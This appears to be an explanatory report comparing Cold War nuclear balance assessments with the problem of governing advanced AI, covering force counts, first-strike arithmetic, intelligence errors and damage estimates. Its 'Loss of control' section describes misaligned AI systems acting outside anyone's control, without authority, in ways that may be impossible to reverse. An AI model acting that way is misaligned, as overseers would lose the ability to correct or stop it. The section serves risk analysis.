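# Cold War nuclear balance assessments as a precedent for advanced AI

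## What were the nuclear balance assessments, and why are they compared with AI?

The nuclear balance assessments were studies, most of them secret at the time, in which American analysts compared the long-range nuclear forces of the United States and the Soviet Union. They began in earnest after the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949 and continued until the Cold War ended. Analysts judged the balance between these forces by their numbers and quality, their survivability (how much of a force would still work after an attack), and each side's doctrine (how it planned to use its forces). Governments wanted the assessments to help them decide how many missiles and bombers to buy, judge whether Moscow might see a chance to attack, and choose what to ask for in negotiations.

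People who study advanced AI have gone back to this history. Advanced AI here means systems at or beyond the 2026 frontier, up to ones that outperform people at nearly all tasks. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on the nuclear record for lessons about governing AI. Much of the interest is in the race between the United States and China. But even without a rival, a developer might lose control of its own system, and where there are competitors, the harm might fall on all of them too. Cold War analysts dealt with versions of both problems, though the same office seldom handled both.

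### A two-country example

Suppose countries A and B each have 100 missiles in fixed silos, and each knows where the other's silos are. Each missile carries one warhead, with an 80 percent chance of destroying the silo it is aimed at.

If A fires all its missiles at B's silos, it destroys about 80 of them. This is a first strike, an attack meant to disarm a rival before the rival can fire. It is also a counterforce attack, because it targets weapons rather than cities or industry. B can then retaliate against A's cities with its surviving missiles, about 20 of them, in a second strike. A would then have no missiles left and would have lost perhaps 20 cities, so its leaders would have been foolish to attack.

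If every missile carries three warheads that can fly to different targets, A needs only 67 missiles to put two warheads on every silo in B. If the two warheads succeed or fail independently, a silo has a 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 percent, chance of surviving both. B keeps about four missiles with 12 warheads, while A still has 33 missiles with 99. B's leaders can retaliate and expect a much larger reply, or they can give in. B would gain the same advantage by striking first. In a crisis, each government would know that it could lose nearly its whole force by waiting, so each would have a reason to strike first even if it did not want a war.

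Finally, suppose each country moves 30 of its missiles to submarines that the other cannot find. A first strike cannot destroy those 30 missiles, which carry 90 warheads in total. Each side can now devastate the other no matter who strikes first, which is called mutual vulnerability. First-strike stability is the degree to which neither side gains by striking first in a crisis. It is low when all the triple-warhead missiles are in silos, and much higher once part of each force is at sea. Each side had 100 missiles throughout, so a missile count alone is a poor measure of who is safe.

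Each part of the example has a counterpart in documents that the historian William Burr collected for the National Security Archive, a research library in Washington. *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War* (Burr 2020) summarizes a mid-1950s speech by General Curtis LeMay, who ran the Air Force's Strategic Air Command. LeMay thought the threat to cities impressed the public, while professional soldiers feared losing the means to deliver their weapons. His plan called for immediate attack on 954 targets. Around the same time, a Navy study recommended missile submarines on the grounds that no other missile-launching system had "assurance of survival when deployed in small numbers". Missiles with several warheads followed, and proposals to ban them failed.

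Besides bombers and bases, LeMay's list included government and military control centers, which the example leaves out. A country might keep plenty of missiles and still be unable to retaliate if everyone with the authority to order it was dead or unable to get a message through.

### Who did the assessing

No single body was in charge of the subject. The main ones, roughly in order of appearance, were these:

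- From 1943, the weapons laboratories. Los Alamos designed the first atomic bombs; Livermore and Sandia joined it after the war. Their scientists and engineers knew what the weapons would do, and also how they might go wrong in a fire or a crash.
- From 1946, RAND, which began as an Army Air Forces project and became an independent research corporation in California. In 1952, months before the first hydrogen bomb test, Bernard Brodie, Charles Hitch and Ernst Plesset of RAND worked out what such bombs would do to cities. They concluded that large-scale use by both countries against cities "would not fall short of national suicide for both sides". Their findings went as far up as President Truman.
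- From 1947, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). Its analysts led the drafting of National Intelligence Estimates, the government's agreed judgments of what forces the Soviet Union had and what it would probably build.
- From the mid-1950s to 1965, the Net Evaluation Subcommittee, a small secret body under the National Security Council that estimated the damage both countries would suffer in a nuclear war.
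- From 1961, the systems analysts whom Defense Secretary Robert McNamara brought into the Pentagon, several of them from RAND. They compared the cost and effect of alternative forces. McNamara sized the strategic forces by "assured destruction", the ability to absorb an attack and still inflict a set level of damage on the Soviet Union.
- From 1973, the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment under Andrew Marshall, an economist who had spent 1949 to 1972 at RAND and then worked for the National Security Council.

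The military also made its own assessments. In early 1949 a panel under Lieutenant General H. R. Harmon examined the war plan then in force, which called for dropping 133 atomic bombs on 75 Soviet cities. The panel expected the attack to reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent but did not expect it to force a surrender. Because the Soviet Union had no bomb yet, the panel had to estimate only the nuclear damage the United States could inflict. After the first Soviet test that August, assessments also had to consider the damage the United States could suffer.

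Net assessment, which takes its name from Marshall's office, compares two or more rivals by studying them together over the long term. Its purpose is to diagnose the competition, not to prescribe policy. Skypek (2010), in *Evaluating Military Balances Through the Lens of Net Assessment*, warns against confusing it with a threat assessment. An intelligence estimate of Soviet missiles, for example, describes the adversary, while a net assessment must also examine one's own side just as objectively, a task most ministries welcome less. The systems analysts used diagnosis to help a secretary of defense decide what to buy.

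A directive created the office on paper in December 1971, and Marshall ran it from the autumn of 1973 until January 2015. It was never large. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put it at about a dozen staff with a research budget of roughly $20 million, which it called "budget dust" by Pentagon standards (CNAS, 2025). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth closed the office on 13 March 2025, as reported in Breaking Defense's *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists* (2025). He restored it that October on a smaller budget, although the Office of the Secretary of War Historical Office's *Department of Defense Key Officials* (2026) still lists it under disestablished positions.

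The Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff, which wrote the war plan, worked apart from all of these analysts, in Nebraska and with little civilian scrutiny. By Burr's account, it drew up plans without reference to guidance that Presidents Carter and Reagan had issued, such as options for sparing cities, and Pentagon civilians gained some control over the process only in the mid-1980s. An analyst who inferred American doctrine from the president's directives could therefore have been describing a policy that the war plan did not follow. The written record is also incomplete. Much of the history of war planning remains classified, and Skypek found in 2010 that many primary sources on net assessment were still secret and that people learned the craft mostly by apprenticeship.

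### Four dangers

Nuclear weapons posed at least four dangers that are easy to confuse, and these bodies did not all worry about the same one.

In the two-country example, the danger is a deliberate attack by the rival. B's leaders compare the two countries' forces, decide they would come out ahead, and fire. Comparisons of the nuclear balance were mainly about this danger.

A war that neither side intended could begin without any such calculation. The main case is inadvertent war, in which leaders deliberately start a war because of a false alarm or because they have misread the other side. On 24 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the United States put the Strategic Air Command at Defcon 2, one step below its highest state of readiness. It would have been hard for Moscow to tell whether the American bombers were being readied to deter an attack or to launch one.

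A country's own nuclear weapons can fail or be misused even if it has no rival. Accidental use is a detonation or launch that nobody intended, caused by a fault, a crash, a fire or a mistake. Unauthorized use is a deliberate detonation or launch by someone without the authority to order it. People have worried about who could use the bomb almost since it was invented. In July 1948, during the Soviet blockade of West Berlin, senior defense officials asked Truman to hand custody of atomic weapons to the armed services. He refused and kept them with the civilian Atomic Energy Commission, though he later relaxed that position.

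Lastly, the physical effects of nuclear weapons could reach the country that used them. Wind carries radioactive fallout across borders, so fallout from A's attack could drift back over A or its allies even if B never retaliated. The RAND verdict of "national suicide" concerned bombing by both sides, so it was largely about retaliation. Senior officials did not always grasp the fallout problem. In the 1950s, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles understated the fallout hazards of low-yield weapons at a press conference, and Gerard Smith, the State Department's atomic energy adviser, took him aside afterwards.

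The dangers should be considered separately because a remedy for one can worsen another. Burr recounts that in January 1961, the day before John F. Kennedy took office, President Dwight Eisenhower and General Andrew Goodpaster briefed him on the contents of the president's emergency satchel, later known as the Football. It held a book on the advance authorizations then in force for using atomic weapons. According to the record of the briefing, these were meant to ensure that "the U.S. could not be caught by surprise". This makes sense as protection against a deliberate attack on Washington, because killing the president would not prevent retaliation. But each additional officer who may fire without asking might do so by mistake, or in a crisis that the president was about to settle. An analyst who looked only at the balance would count advance authorization as a gain, because the added risk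 appears in a different kind of study.

### Loss of control

Loss of control of AI is a situation in which AI systems act outside anyone's control and regaining control is very difficult or impossible. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the safety organization Apollo Research, collected definitions from governments and researchers and found no consensus. Under the Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities, the term applies only when there is "no clear path to regaining control". The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not necessarily treat the loss as irreversible. A US Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal defines it much more broadly, including a system that merely operates beyond the scope its designers intended. In defense, "loss of control" can also mean that an adversary has obtained a nuclear weapon.

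Stix and colleagues deal with the spread by sorting 12 scenarios from the literature into three degrees, according to how much harm they do and how hard it is to stop. "Deviation" is harm or inconvenience that people can contain fairly easily. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult, perhaps very expensive, but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. The definition at the start of this passage covers the bounded and strict degrees but not deviation. That seems right for a comparison with nuclear weapons, since a chatbot that ignores an instruction has no useful nuclear counterpart.

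Of the four nuclear dangers, the failure or misuse of one's own weapons is the closest to loss of control, because neither requires an enemy to act. Stix and colleagues name two possible triggers for loss of control: misalignment, where a system's aims differ from those its makers intended, and malfunction, which they expect to happen occasionally even if someone solves misalignment. A malfunction is fairly similar to a nuclear accident. Misalignment is more like unauthorized use, except that the system itself would be acting without authority, rather than an officer. The harm from loss of control could also spread like fallout to rivals and to countries that had not built such systems, whereas the damage from an accidental warhead explosion is confined to one place unless somebody mistakes it for an attack.

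Experts disagree about how likely loss of control is. Stix and colleagues think society will very likely encounter such a threat at some point, but their argument is a theoretical one about where AI use is heading, and they don't estimate a probability. Hatz lists disagreement about risks among the differences that critics cite against the nuclear comparison. This difference is real, because after August 1945 it was clear that an atomic bomb could destroy a city.

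Even so, the nuclear record appeals to people writing now because it concerns a technology with civilian and military uses, harm on the scale of whole societies, and two powers in intense competition. Hatz also found that many authors use the record in ways that do not require AI to closely resemble nuclear technology. They borrow concepts, as Dan Hendrycks and colleagues did when they turned mutual vulnerability into a proposal for deterring any one state's bid for AI dominance. They look for warnings in failed schemes such as the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put atomic technology under an international authority. Some only want to show that governments have discussed very ambitious controls before.

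Lawmakers have made it somewhat more urgent to assess the risk of losing control of AI. California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in 2025, includes loss of control among the critical safety incidents that frontier developers should identify and report. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would have the Department of Energy, which also owns the nuclear weapons laboratories, evaluate how likely loss of control is.

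In Congress, however, the comparison can be about winning. At a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing on 19 May 2026 (*To Receive Testimony on the Science and Technology Priorities*, 2026), Senator Elissa Slotkin likened the contest over AI to "the nuclear race" and said that it matters who gets the most capable AI first. She put China 6 to 12 months behind. Her comparison addresses the danger from a deliberate rival but not the other three dangers. At the same hearing, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that the department had signed agreements with virtually all the leading AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks. Six months earlier, Stix and colleagues had predicted much the same pressure, with competition drawing AI into military and other critical work, where losing control of it would do the most damage.

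## How did analysts compare the two nuclear forces, and how often were they wrong?

American analysts compared the two nuclear forces mainly by adding up the weapons on each side and by calculating how many each would have left after the other attacked. The arithmetic was fairly simple, but much of it rested on guesses about Soviet weapons, and some of those guesses were wrong by hundreds of missiles.

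### Adding up the weapons

The simplest comparisons are static measures, in which an analyst adds up one characteristic of the weapons, such as explosive yield, across the whole force. The CIA's *US-USSR Offensive Strategic Force Balance* (1976), then secret, covers the common static measures from 1965 to 1976. The United States led on every simple measure in the mid-1960s, but by 1976 each country led on some.

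| Measure | What analysts added up | Leader in 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery vehicles | Missile launchers and long-range bombers | Soviet Union |
| Missile warheads | Warheads with separate targets | United States |
| All weapons | Missile warheads plus the weapons on bombers | United States |
| Throw-weight | The weight of warheads, decoys and releasing gear that missiles can carry | Soviet Union |
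| Throw-weight plus bomber payload | The same, plus the weight of bomber weapons | Roughly even |
| Equivalent megatonnage | Explosive yield, adjusted for the area it destroys | Soviet Union |
| K factor | Adjusted yield divided by the square of the aiming error | United States |

The leads differ because the two countries had built different kinds of force. From 1963 the United States deployed the Minuteman, a small, cheap and fairly accurate intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM). The United States stopped at 1,054 ICBMs in 1967 and, from 1970, put more warheads on each missile, with three on the Minuteman III and about ten on the submarine-launched Poseidon. It also kept a large bomber fleet. The Soviet Union kept adding launchers, many of them for much bigger missiles, and took about five years longer to deploy missiles whose warheads could hit separate targets. The CIA did not know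 why the Soviet Union had built so many of the very large SS-9 missiles. They might have been meant to make up for poor accuracy, to counter the American Titan II, or to attack silos.

In 1976, the Soviet Union led in throw-weight (the payload its missiles could carry) and the United States led in warheads, so people on both sides of the argument over whether the United States had fallen behind could cite accurate figures. People worried about throw-weight mostly because the Soviet Union could later fit more warheads on its big missiles, as warheads and guidance systems shrank. Others answered that beyond some level a country has no use for the extra weight. Counting bomber payloads eliminated the Soviet lead, but analysts had no agreed way to convert a bomber's load into missile terms.

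Equivalent megatonnage corrects for the fact that a bigger bomb wastes more of its energy. Santa Fe Corporation's *Measures and Trends U.S. and U.S.S.R. Strategic Force Effectiveness* (1978), a compendium of thirteen measures for the Pentagon's Defense Nuclear Agency, includes the derivation. The blast fills a volume proportional to the yield, so its radius grows with the cube root of the yield, and the area it covers grows with the square of that radius. For N warheads of Y megatons each:

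Equivalent megatonnage = N × Y^(2/3)

Suppose one missile carries a single 20-megaton warhead and another carries ten half-megaton warheads. The first has four times the total yield, 20 megatons against 5. Its equivalent megatonnage, which raises each warhead's yield to the power of 2/3, is only slightly higher, about 7.4 against 6.3. But the CIA used an exponent of 1/2 for yields above one megaton, because the blast from a very large bomb extends beyond the edges of most cities. That lowers the large warhead's score to about 4.5, below the 6.3 for the ten small ones, so two competent analysts could rank the same missiles in opposite orders.

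The CIA's formula also assumed attacks on American cities, and it would have given a different result for Soviet cities. Analysts at Santa Fe Corporation estimated that the Soviet Union could threaten half the American population with about 250 large warheads, while the United States would need more than 1,000 weapons to threaten half the Soviet population. That comparison was rough, because the American figures included the counties around each city and most of the Soviet figures did not.

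Andrew Marshall of the Office of Net Assessment belonged to the working group that chose the compendium's measures. The compendium discusses the limitations and uncertainties of nearly every measure. Launchers were easy to count and became the basis of arms control agreements, but a launcher count gives an old missile the same weight as a new one. The K factor, which the compendium calls counter military potential, rises toward infinity as aiming error approaches zero, so a few very accurate weapons could inflate the total for a whole force. The CIA capped each weapon at 148 units to limit this effect.

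*Essays on Measures of the Strategic Balance* (Kennedy, Fair and colleagues, 1977), written at the Army War College, contains differing views on whether any of these totals measured the right thing. Robert Kennedy argued that neither country could use its long-range nuclear forces to get its way in most disputes, so a lead in them would change little. He thought ships, troops and aircraft that a government might actually use should count for more. Thomas Wilborn held that long-range nuclear forces were still the critical part of the balance, though somewhat overrated.

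### Calculating a first strike

Static totals do not show how much of a force would survive an attack. For that, analysts used an exchange calculation, which works like the earlier two-country example except that they had to derive each warhead's chance of destroying a silo. They needed two distances:

- **Circular error probable (CEP)** is the radius of a circle around the target inside which half the warheads are expected to land. A smaller CEP means better accuracy.
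- **Lethal radius (LR)** is how close a warhead must land to destroy the target. It grows with the warhead's yield and shrinks as the target gets harder.

The method also needed two simplifications. Analysts assumed that misses scatter around the target in a bell-shaped pattern, equally in every direction. They also assumed that a warhead landing inside the lethal radius always destroys the silo and one landing outside never does. With that pattern, the chance of missing by more than a distance r is 0.5^((r/CEP)²). By definition it is one half when r equals the CEP. The chance that one arriving warhead destroys the silo, called the single-shot kill probability, is therefore:

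P = 1 − 0.5^((LR/CEP)²)

If the lethal radius equals the CEP, P is 50 percent. If it is twice the CEP, P is about 94 percent.

In an illustrative attack on 1,000 silos, the attacker sends two warheads at each silo, and the warheads succeed or fail independently. The lethal radius is 0.20 nautical miles (about 370 meters), the CEP is 0.15 nautical miles, and each missile works 80 percent of the time.

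1. LR/CEP is 1.33, and its square is 1.78. Since 0.5^1.78 is about 0.29, a warhead that arrives has a 71 percent chance of destroying the silo.
2. Allowing for missiles that fail, the chance is 0.8 × 0.71, or about 57 percent.
3. A silo therefore has a 43 percent chance of surviving one warhead and about a 19 percent chance of surviving two. About 188 of the 1,000 silos are left.

Changing only the CEP gives very different results:

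| CEP (nautical miles) | CEP (meters) | Kill probability of one arriving warhead | Silos left out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 460 | 36% | 509 |
| 0.20 | 370 | 50% | 360 |
| 0.15 | 280 | 71% | 188 |
| 0.12 | 220 | 85% | 100 |
| 0.10 | 185 | 94% | 62 |

These numbers are plausible. A half-megaton warhead has a lethal radius of 0.20 nautical miles, by the compendium's approximation, against a silo that can withstand 1,000 pounds per square inch (psi) of blast pressure. Analysts generally credited Minuteman silos with that strength in the late 1960s and early 1970s. If the silos could withstand 2,000 psi instead, the lethal radius would drop to 0.16 nautical miles, and about 320 silos would survive at a CEP of 0.15 nautical miles.

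Cutting the CEP by a third, from 0.15 to 0.10, reduces the number of surviving missiles by two-thirds. The attacker would need about 3.4 times the yield to get the same effect from bigger warheads, because the lethal radius grows only with the cube root of yield. When analysts at Santa Fe Corporation varied accuracy, yield and silo hardness in steps of ten percent to test their 1978 calculation, accuracy had the largest effect on the number of surviving missiles.

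Accuracy was also one of the hardest things to observe. Satellites could photograph silos, much as they can photograph data centers today, but the images didn't show how accurate the missiles were. Analysts had to infer a missile's CEP from Soviet tests, and a change in hardware or software could improve it without anyone in Washington noticing. In the example, changing the estimated CEP from 0.15 to 0.20 nautical miles, a difference of about 90 meters, nearly doubles the calculated number of American missiles left to retaliate.

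### What the calculation left out

The compendium's version considered only an attack by one side's land-based missiles on the other's. It left out submarines at sea and bombers, which might scatter to other airfields or already be flying. It also left out the possibility that the defender would get warning and launch before the warheads arrived. The analysts assumed that good timing would prevent fratricide, in which one warhead's explosion destroys or deflects another arriving nearby. The CIA noted in 1976 that the intelligence agencies had only recently come to appreciate that fratricide limited such attacks.

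The assumption that two warheads fail independently is doubtful too. A missile's guidance relies on a model of the Earth's gravity along its path and on survey data for the target's position. An error in either could make both warheads miss in the same direction. The second warhead would then add much less to the chance of destroying the target than the formula suggests.

Most of these omissions made a first strike look easier than it would have been, and leaving out the submarines mattered most. The United States had 31 submarines, each carrying 16 Poseidon missiles with about ten warheads per missile, for a total of nearly 5,000 warheads. The Navy kept about half its missile submarines at sea at any time, so even if the attack in the example had destroyed every silo, about 2,500 submarine warheads would have survived.

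People who worried about the silos had an answer to this, which *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) summarizes. In their view, only the American land-based missiles were accurate enough to hit Soviet silos. If a Soviet strike destroyed those missiles, a president could retaliate only against cities, and the Soviet Union would still have enough missiles to destroy American cities in return. The president might then do nothing, and Soviet leaders who expected that could press harder in a crisis without firing. From the mid-1970s, some analysts compared the throw-weight each side would have left after a first strike, and intelligence estimates soon included similar measures.

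The argument is coherent, but it assumes a Soviet leader would trust the exchange calculation enough to risk the country on it. That leader would be relying on missiles that had never been launched together in such numbers, and on an American president not firing thousands of surviving warheads. Even if the calculation was right, the political advantage might not have existed.

### The bomber gap and the missile gap

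Analysts had to estimate what forces the Soviet Union had before they could run such calculations. Garthoff, in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, compares the early estimates with what the Soviet Union actually built. Podvig uses Soviet documents to do the same for the 1970s and 1980s.

| Subject of the estimate | Estimate | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy bombers, projected in 1955–57 | 700–800 | At most 150, plus 50 tankers | Garthoff |
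| Refueling tankers by 1959, projected in 1954 | 850 | About 70 | Garthoff |
| ICBMs by mid-1961, projected in December 1957 | Up to 500 | 4 | Garthoff |
| ICBMs by mid-1963, projected in August 1960 | Up to 700 | 209 | Garthoff |
| CEP of the first Soviet missiles with separately targeted warheads | 470 m, later about 400 m | 650–700 m | Podvig |
| CEP of the improved versions, in tests from 1977 | 220–280 m | 350–400 m | Podvig |
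| Hardness of the strongest silos around 1980 | 5,000 psi or more | 1,500 psi | Podvig |

The "bomber gap" was the fear that the Soviet Union would soon have more long-range bombers than the United States. Analysts had little information about Soviet aircraft production, so they relied on assumptions about how many bombers Moscow must need. The CIA at first accepted the Air Force's projections. Its analysts then studied the aircraft factories, using U-2 spy plane photographs and other evidence, and by 1958 the projected gap had disappeared.

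By then a "missile gap" was replacing it. Between 1954 and early 1957, analysts expected the first operational Soviet ICBMs in 1960 or 1961, which was about right. In the second half of 1957, the Soviet Union tested an ICBM and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Analysts then moved the expected date up to 1958 or 1959 and forecast a rapid buildup.

Analysts also disagreed about what the evidence meant. The Soviet Union almost stopped testing ICBMs for a time in 1958 and 1959. Air Force intelligence took this as a sign that the missile worked and was already going into service. The CIA, Army and Navy suspected technical problems, and they were right. Satellite photographs settled the question in 1961. The Soviet Union had put only a handful of its bulky first ICBMs into service and was waiting for a better design.

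The Air Force, which ran the American bombers and ICBMs, gave the highest estimates throughout, and the Army and Navy gave the lowest. This is consistent with each service leaning toward the answer that helped its budget. Garthoff, however, mainly blames missing information and a habit of assuming the worst. Estimators thought an underestimate could bring disaster, while an overestimate would only mean buying more weapons than necessary. He adds that they almost never considered that Soviet plans might be partly a response to American ones. If so, an overestimate could lead Washington to build more weapons, and Moscow could respond by building the force that the estimate had wrongly predicted.

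### Underestimates and Team B

Analysts also underestimated the size of the Soviet army in the early 1950s and the number of Soviet medium bombers from 1954 to 1957. In a 1974 article in the magazine *Foreign Policy*, Albert Wohlstetter, a University of Chicago professor who had earlier worked at RAND, accused the CIA of systematically underestimating how many missiles the Soviet Union was deploying.

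The growth behind his complaint was real. The Soviet Union had 209 operational ICBM launchers in 1965 and about 1,450 in 1971. In June 1961 the Air Force had forecast up to 1,450 by mid-1966, which was far too high for that date but close to the number reached five years later. Someone who looked only at the missile gap would have concluded that the agencies overestimated Soviet forces, but the late 1960s alone could have suggested that they underestimated them.

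In May 1976 George H. W. Bush, then head of the CIA, approved an experiment to test the charge. Outside experts would study the same secret data as the government's estimators and reach their own conclusions. One panel looked at air defenses, another at missile accuracy and a third at Soviet strategic objectives. "Team B" usually refers to the third panel, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes.

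In *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), Team B acknowledged that the organizers had picked its members because they took a more somber view of the Soviet threat than the official consensus, and that twelve weeks was too short. But it was confident in its main criticism, that the estimators had concentrated on what technical sensors could measure and had then explained it by "mirror-imaging", assuming that Soviet leaders thought like American ones. Americans mostly saw nuclear war as mutual suicide, so the estimators assumed that Moscow did too. Team B believed that Soviet leaders thought they could fight and win such a war, and it warned that the threat might peak around 1980 to 1983.

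Mirror-imaging is a real mistake, and the estimators could fairly be accused of it. Team B was also right that judging each Soviet program separately could hide their combined effect. But Team B explicitly did not attempt a net assessment. It discussed American forces only in passing and did not try to judge whether the Soviet Union could succeed. Even if Team B was right about what Soviet generals wanted, analysts still had to work out whether Soviet missiles could achieve it.

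### What the Soviet archives showed

Estimates of the threat to American missile silos depended heavily on the accuracy of Soviet missiles. After the 1976 exercise, official estimates of the CEP of the newest Soviet missiles fell modestly, from 470 meters to about 400. Then in October 1977 the Soviet Union began testing improved versions, and American analysts apparently mistook them for a more advanced generation that they had not expected until the 1980s. They estimated the CEP of these missiles at 220 to 280 meters. By 1981 an official estimate put the share of Minuteman silos that Soviet missiles could destroy at 75 to 80 percent, rising to about 90 percent by the mid-1980s. The period before new American missiles would be ready was called the "window of vulnerability".

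Podvig, then at Stanford University, checked these figures against the papers of Vitalii Kataev in the Hoover Institution archive, which include results from Soviet flight tests. The improved missiles had a CEP of 350 to 400 meters. The Soviet Union did not decide to develop missiles with a CEP as low as 220 meters until 1983, and it first deployed them in 1988. By Podvig's calculation, the Soviet force in 1991 barely had the ability to destroy silos that American intelligence had attributed to it ten years earlier.

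The original estimate of 470 meters already overstated the missiles' accuracy, since the first ones had a CEP of 650 to 700 meters. The official estimators were therefore overestimating this part of the threat before the 1976 panels met, and their revision afterwards increased the error.

American analysts also overestimated how well Soviet missiles would survive an attack. In 1978 they thought about 650 of some 1,400 Soviet silo-based missiles would survive an American first strike. Podvig estimates that about 300 would have survived in 1979. About 40 percent of the silos were still soft, and most of those could withstand only 30 psi of blast pressure. The American analysts also projected in 1978 that by 1988 only about 17 of 1,000 American silo-based missiles would survive a Soviet strike.

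Podvig concludes that the window of vulnerability did not exist. The flight tests are strong evidence for this, much stronger than the recollections of retired officers that historians had relied on before. He overstates the case slightly when he adds that the Soviet force could never have destroyed most of the Minuteman missiles. By his own account, it had roughly that ability on paper in 1991, though this was too late to matter to the argument of the late 1970s.

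Team B's defenders reply that the panel mainly examined Soviet strategy, not hardware. Pipes said in 2003 that it had dealt only with Soviet nuclear strategy, and that later evidence had completely confirmed that this strategy differed from the American one. Derek Leebaert, a historian of the Cold War, accepts that the report contained mistakes but argues that Russian sources support it on the key issues. He also says that the CIA conceded the essential points about Soviet war strategy when it debated Team B in 1976.

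The political scientist Richard Betts probably has the best explanation of why both camps feel vindicated. Soviet doctrine for fighting a nuclear war, if one came, was plainly offensive, and hardly anyone disputed this. But the evidence suggested much more strongly that Soviet leaders were determined to avoid nuclear war, almost whatever that required, than that they wanted one or would seriously risk one for political gain. Pipes had compared Soviet military plans with American political aims, which would have looked different even if the two governments had been equally cautious.

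The archives give some support to Betts's distinction. According to Podvig, Soviet leaders argued in the late 1960s and early 1970s over whether to keep a vulnerable force useful mainly for striking first, and chose to build one that could survive an attack and retaliate. They spent heavily on missiles that could be launched after a nuclear attack, and did not deploy a guided warhead that would have made their missiles much more accurate. This is weaker evidence than the flight tests, because a force that can survive an attack is also useful to a country that plans to strike first and fears retaliation. But it is hard to see why a government racing to destroy American silos would not have deployed that warhead.

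The United States responded to the supposed window of vulnerability with new weapons, including the MX, a large land-based missile with several warheads. In 1983 a presidential commission under Brent Scowcroft found that a disarming Soviet attack was virtually impossible. It recommended putting the MX in existing Minuteman silos, which had supposedly been too vulnerable to rely on.

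## How did analysts assess damage that would fall on both sides?

American analysts assessed shared damage mainly by working through hypothetical wars on paper and estimating the deaths in both countries. The Net Evaluation Subcommittee, which did this most thoroughly, at first concluded that the United States would end a war in a better position than the Soviet Union. By 1963 it had concluded that neither country could escape enormous losses, whoever struck first. Scientists also studied whether a bomb might ignite the atmosphere and whether smoke from burning cities might cool the planet, which could harm both sides even if the enemy did not shoot back.

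### The Net Evaluation Subcommittee

Earlier studies usually estimated damage to only one side. In the mid-1950s, the Pentagon's Weapons Systems Evaluation Group estimated that American air attacks would kill 60 million people in the Soviet bloc and destroy 118 of 134 major Soviet cities. It asked nine social scientists and psychologists whether the Soviet Union would then keep fighting, but they had no basis for a quantitative answer. The subcommittee's forerunners looked only at Soviet attacks on the United States and a few of its forces abroad. One of them, whose report appears in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1952–1954, National Security Affairs*, declined to judge whether Moscow would start a war.

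President Eisenhower's National Security Council set up the Net Evaluation Subcommittee in 1955. The council's *Report by the Net Evaluation Subcommittee* quotes the subcommittee's directive, which was to regularly evaluate the Soviet ability to "inflict direct injury upon the continental United States". In 1956 the staff was told to examine the American attack in detail too. A general ran the staff and briefed the president each year. The work was so secret that the subcommittee's name reached the press only once, when a deputy director died in a plane crash.

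The Net Evaluation Subcommittee's *Oral Report* (1963) sets out the method in its most developed form:

1. The staff chose dates for a series of wars, one each July from 1964 to 1968, and played each war twice, with a different country striking first.
2. They gave the United States the forces it planned to have and the Soviet Union the forces that intelligence agencies expected. They kept strategy, alert levels and targeting rules constant so that the years would be comparable.
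3. They played each war to the end of the first full exchange and recorded how many weapons and megatons landed on each type of target.
4. A military computing center converted those totals into deaths, injuries and lost industry.

The staff did not say what the war was about or estimate how likely it was. In *The End of Victory*, Kaplan writes that presidents got estimates of the expected damage from the subcommittee and of the probability of a surprise attack from the intelligence agencies.

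The National Security Archive's *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs* (2014) contains the released summaries, which give these results:

| Report | Imagined war | American deaths | Deaths on the other side | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 1960, Soviet attack | 46 million on full alert, 85 million if surprised | Heavy, from fallout and from blast around military targets | Both countries devastated |
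| 1958 | 1961, Soviet attack | 50 million | 196 million across the Soviet bloc and China after 30 days | "Balance of strength" with the United States |
| 1959 | 1962, Soviet attack with US forces on alert | 60 million within a year | 96 million in the Soviet Union | Soviet Union worse hit, war not settled |
| 1961 | 1963, Soviet surprise attack | 48–71 million | 67 million in the Soviet Union and 76 million in China after a month | Destruction almost too vast to assess |
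| 1962 | 1965, either side first | Many millions | Many millions | Net balance favors the United States |
| 1963 | 1964–68, Soviet Union first | 93 million, rising to 134 million | About 140 million in the Soviet Union | Neither side escapes very severe damage |
| 1963 | 1964, United States first | 63 million | About 140 million in the Soviet Union | Same |

The differences between the rows reflect changes in assumptions as well as in weapons. In the 1957 study, American bombers aimed only at military and government targets. The next year Eisenhower had the staff add cities, and the plan covered every city in the bloc with more than 25,000 people and put 100 megatons on Moscow. A good part of the 196 million deaths therefore came from the American choice of targets. The 1957 study also made the odd assumption, favorable to the American side, that the Soviet attack would begin with smuggled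 bombs exploding in New York and Washington. Those explosions warned the Strategic Air Command in time to launch its alert bombers.

Eisenhower thought the hypothetical 1958 attack was about as destructive as it needed to be, and that there was a limit to what human beings could endure. He asked which targets would best deter Moscow. In October 1959 the staff recommended an "optimum mix" of military targets and cities, with a 90 percent chance of achieving the desired damage. They believed such an attack would let the United States eventually prevail, but warned that this would become doubtful once the Soviet Union had long-range missiles. Their recommendation became the basis of the first unified American war plan, the Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP). George Kistiakowsky, the White House science adviser, thought the 90 percent rule produced overkill.

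Kennedy heard his first briefing on 20 July 1961, during the Berlin crisis. His remark to Secretary of State Dean Rusk, "And we call ourselves the human race," may have followed that briefing. The released summary describes a Soviet surprise attack and American retaliation. It therefore doesn't support the interpretation in The American Prospect (1994), which published notes of the meeting as evidence of a planned American first strike. Burr (2000), in *U.S. Planning for War in Europe, 1963-64*, calls the subcommittee's role strictly analytical. In 1962 and 1963, however, it studied American preemption, a first strike launched in the belief that the other side was about to attack.

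### Why striking first stopped helping

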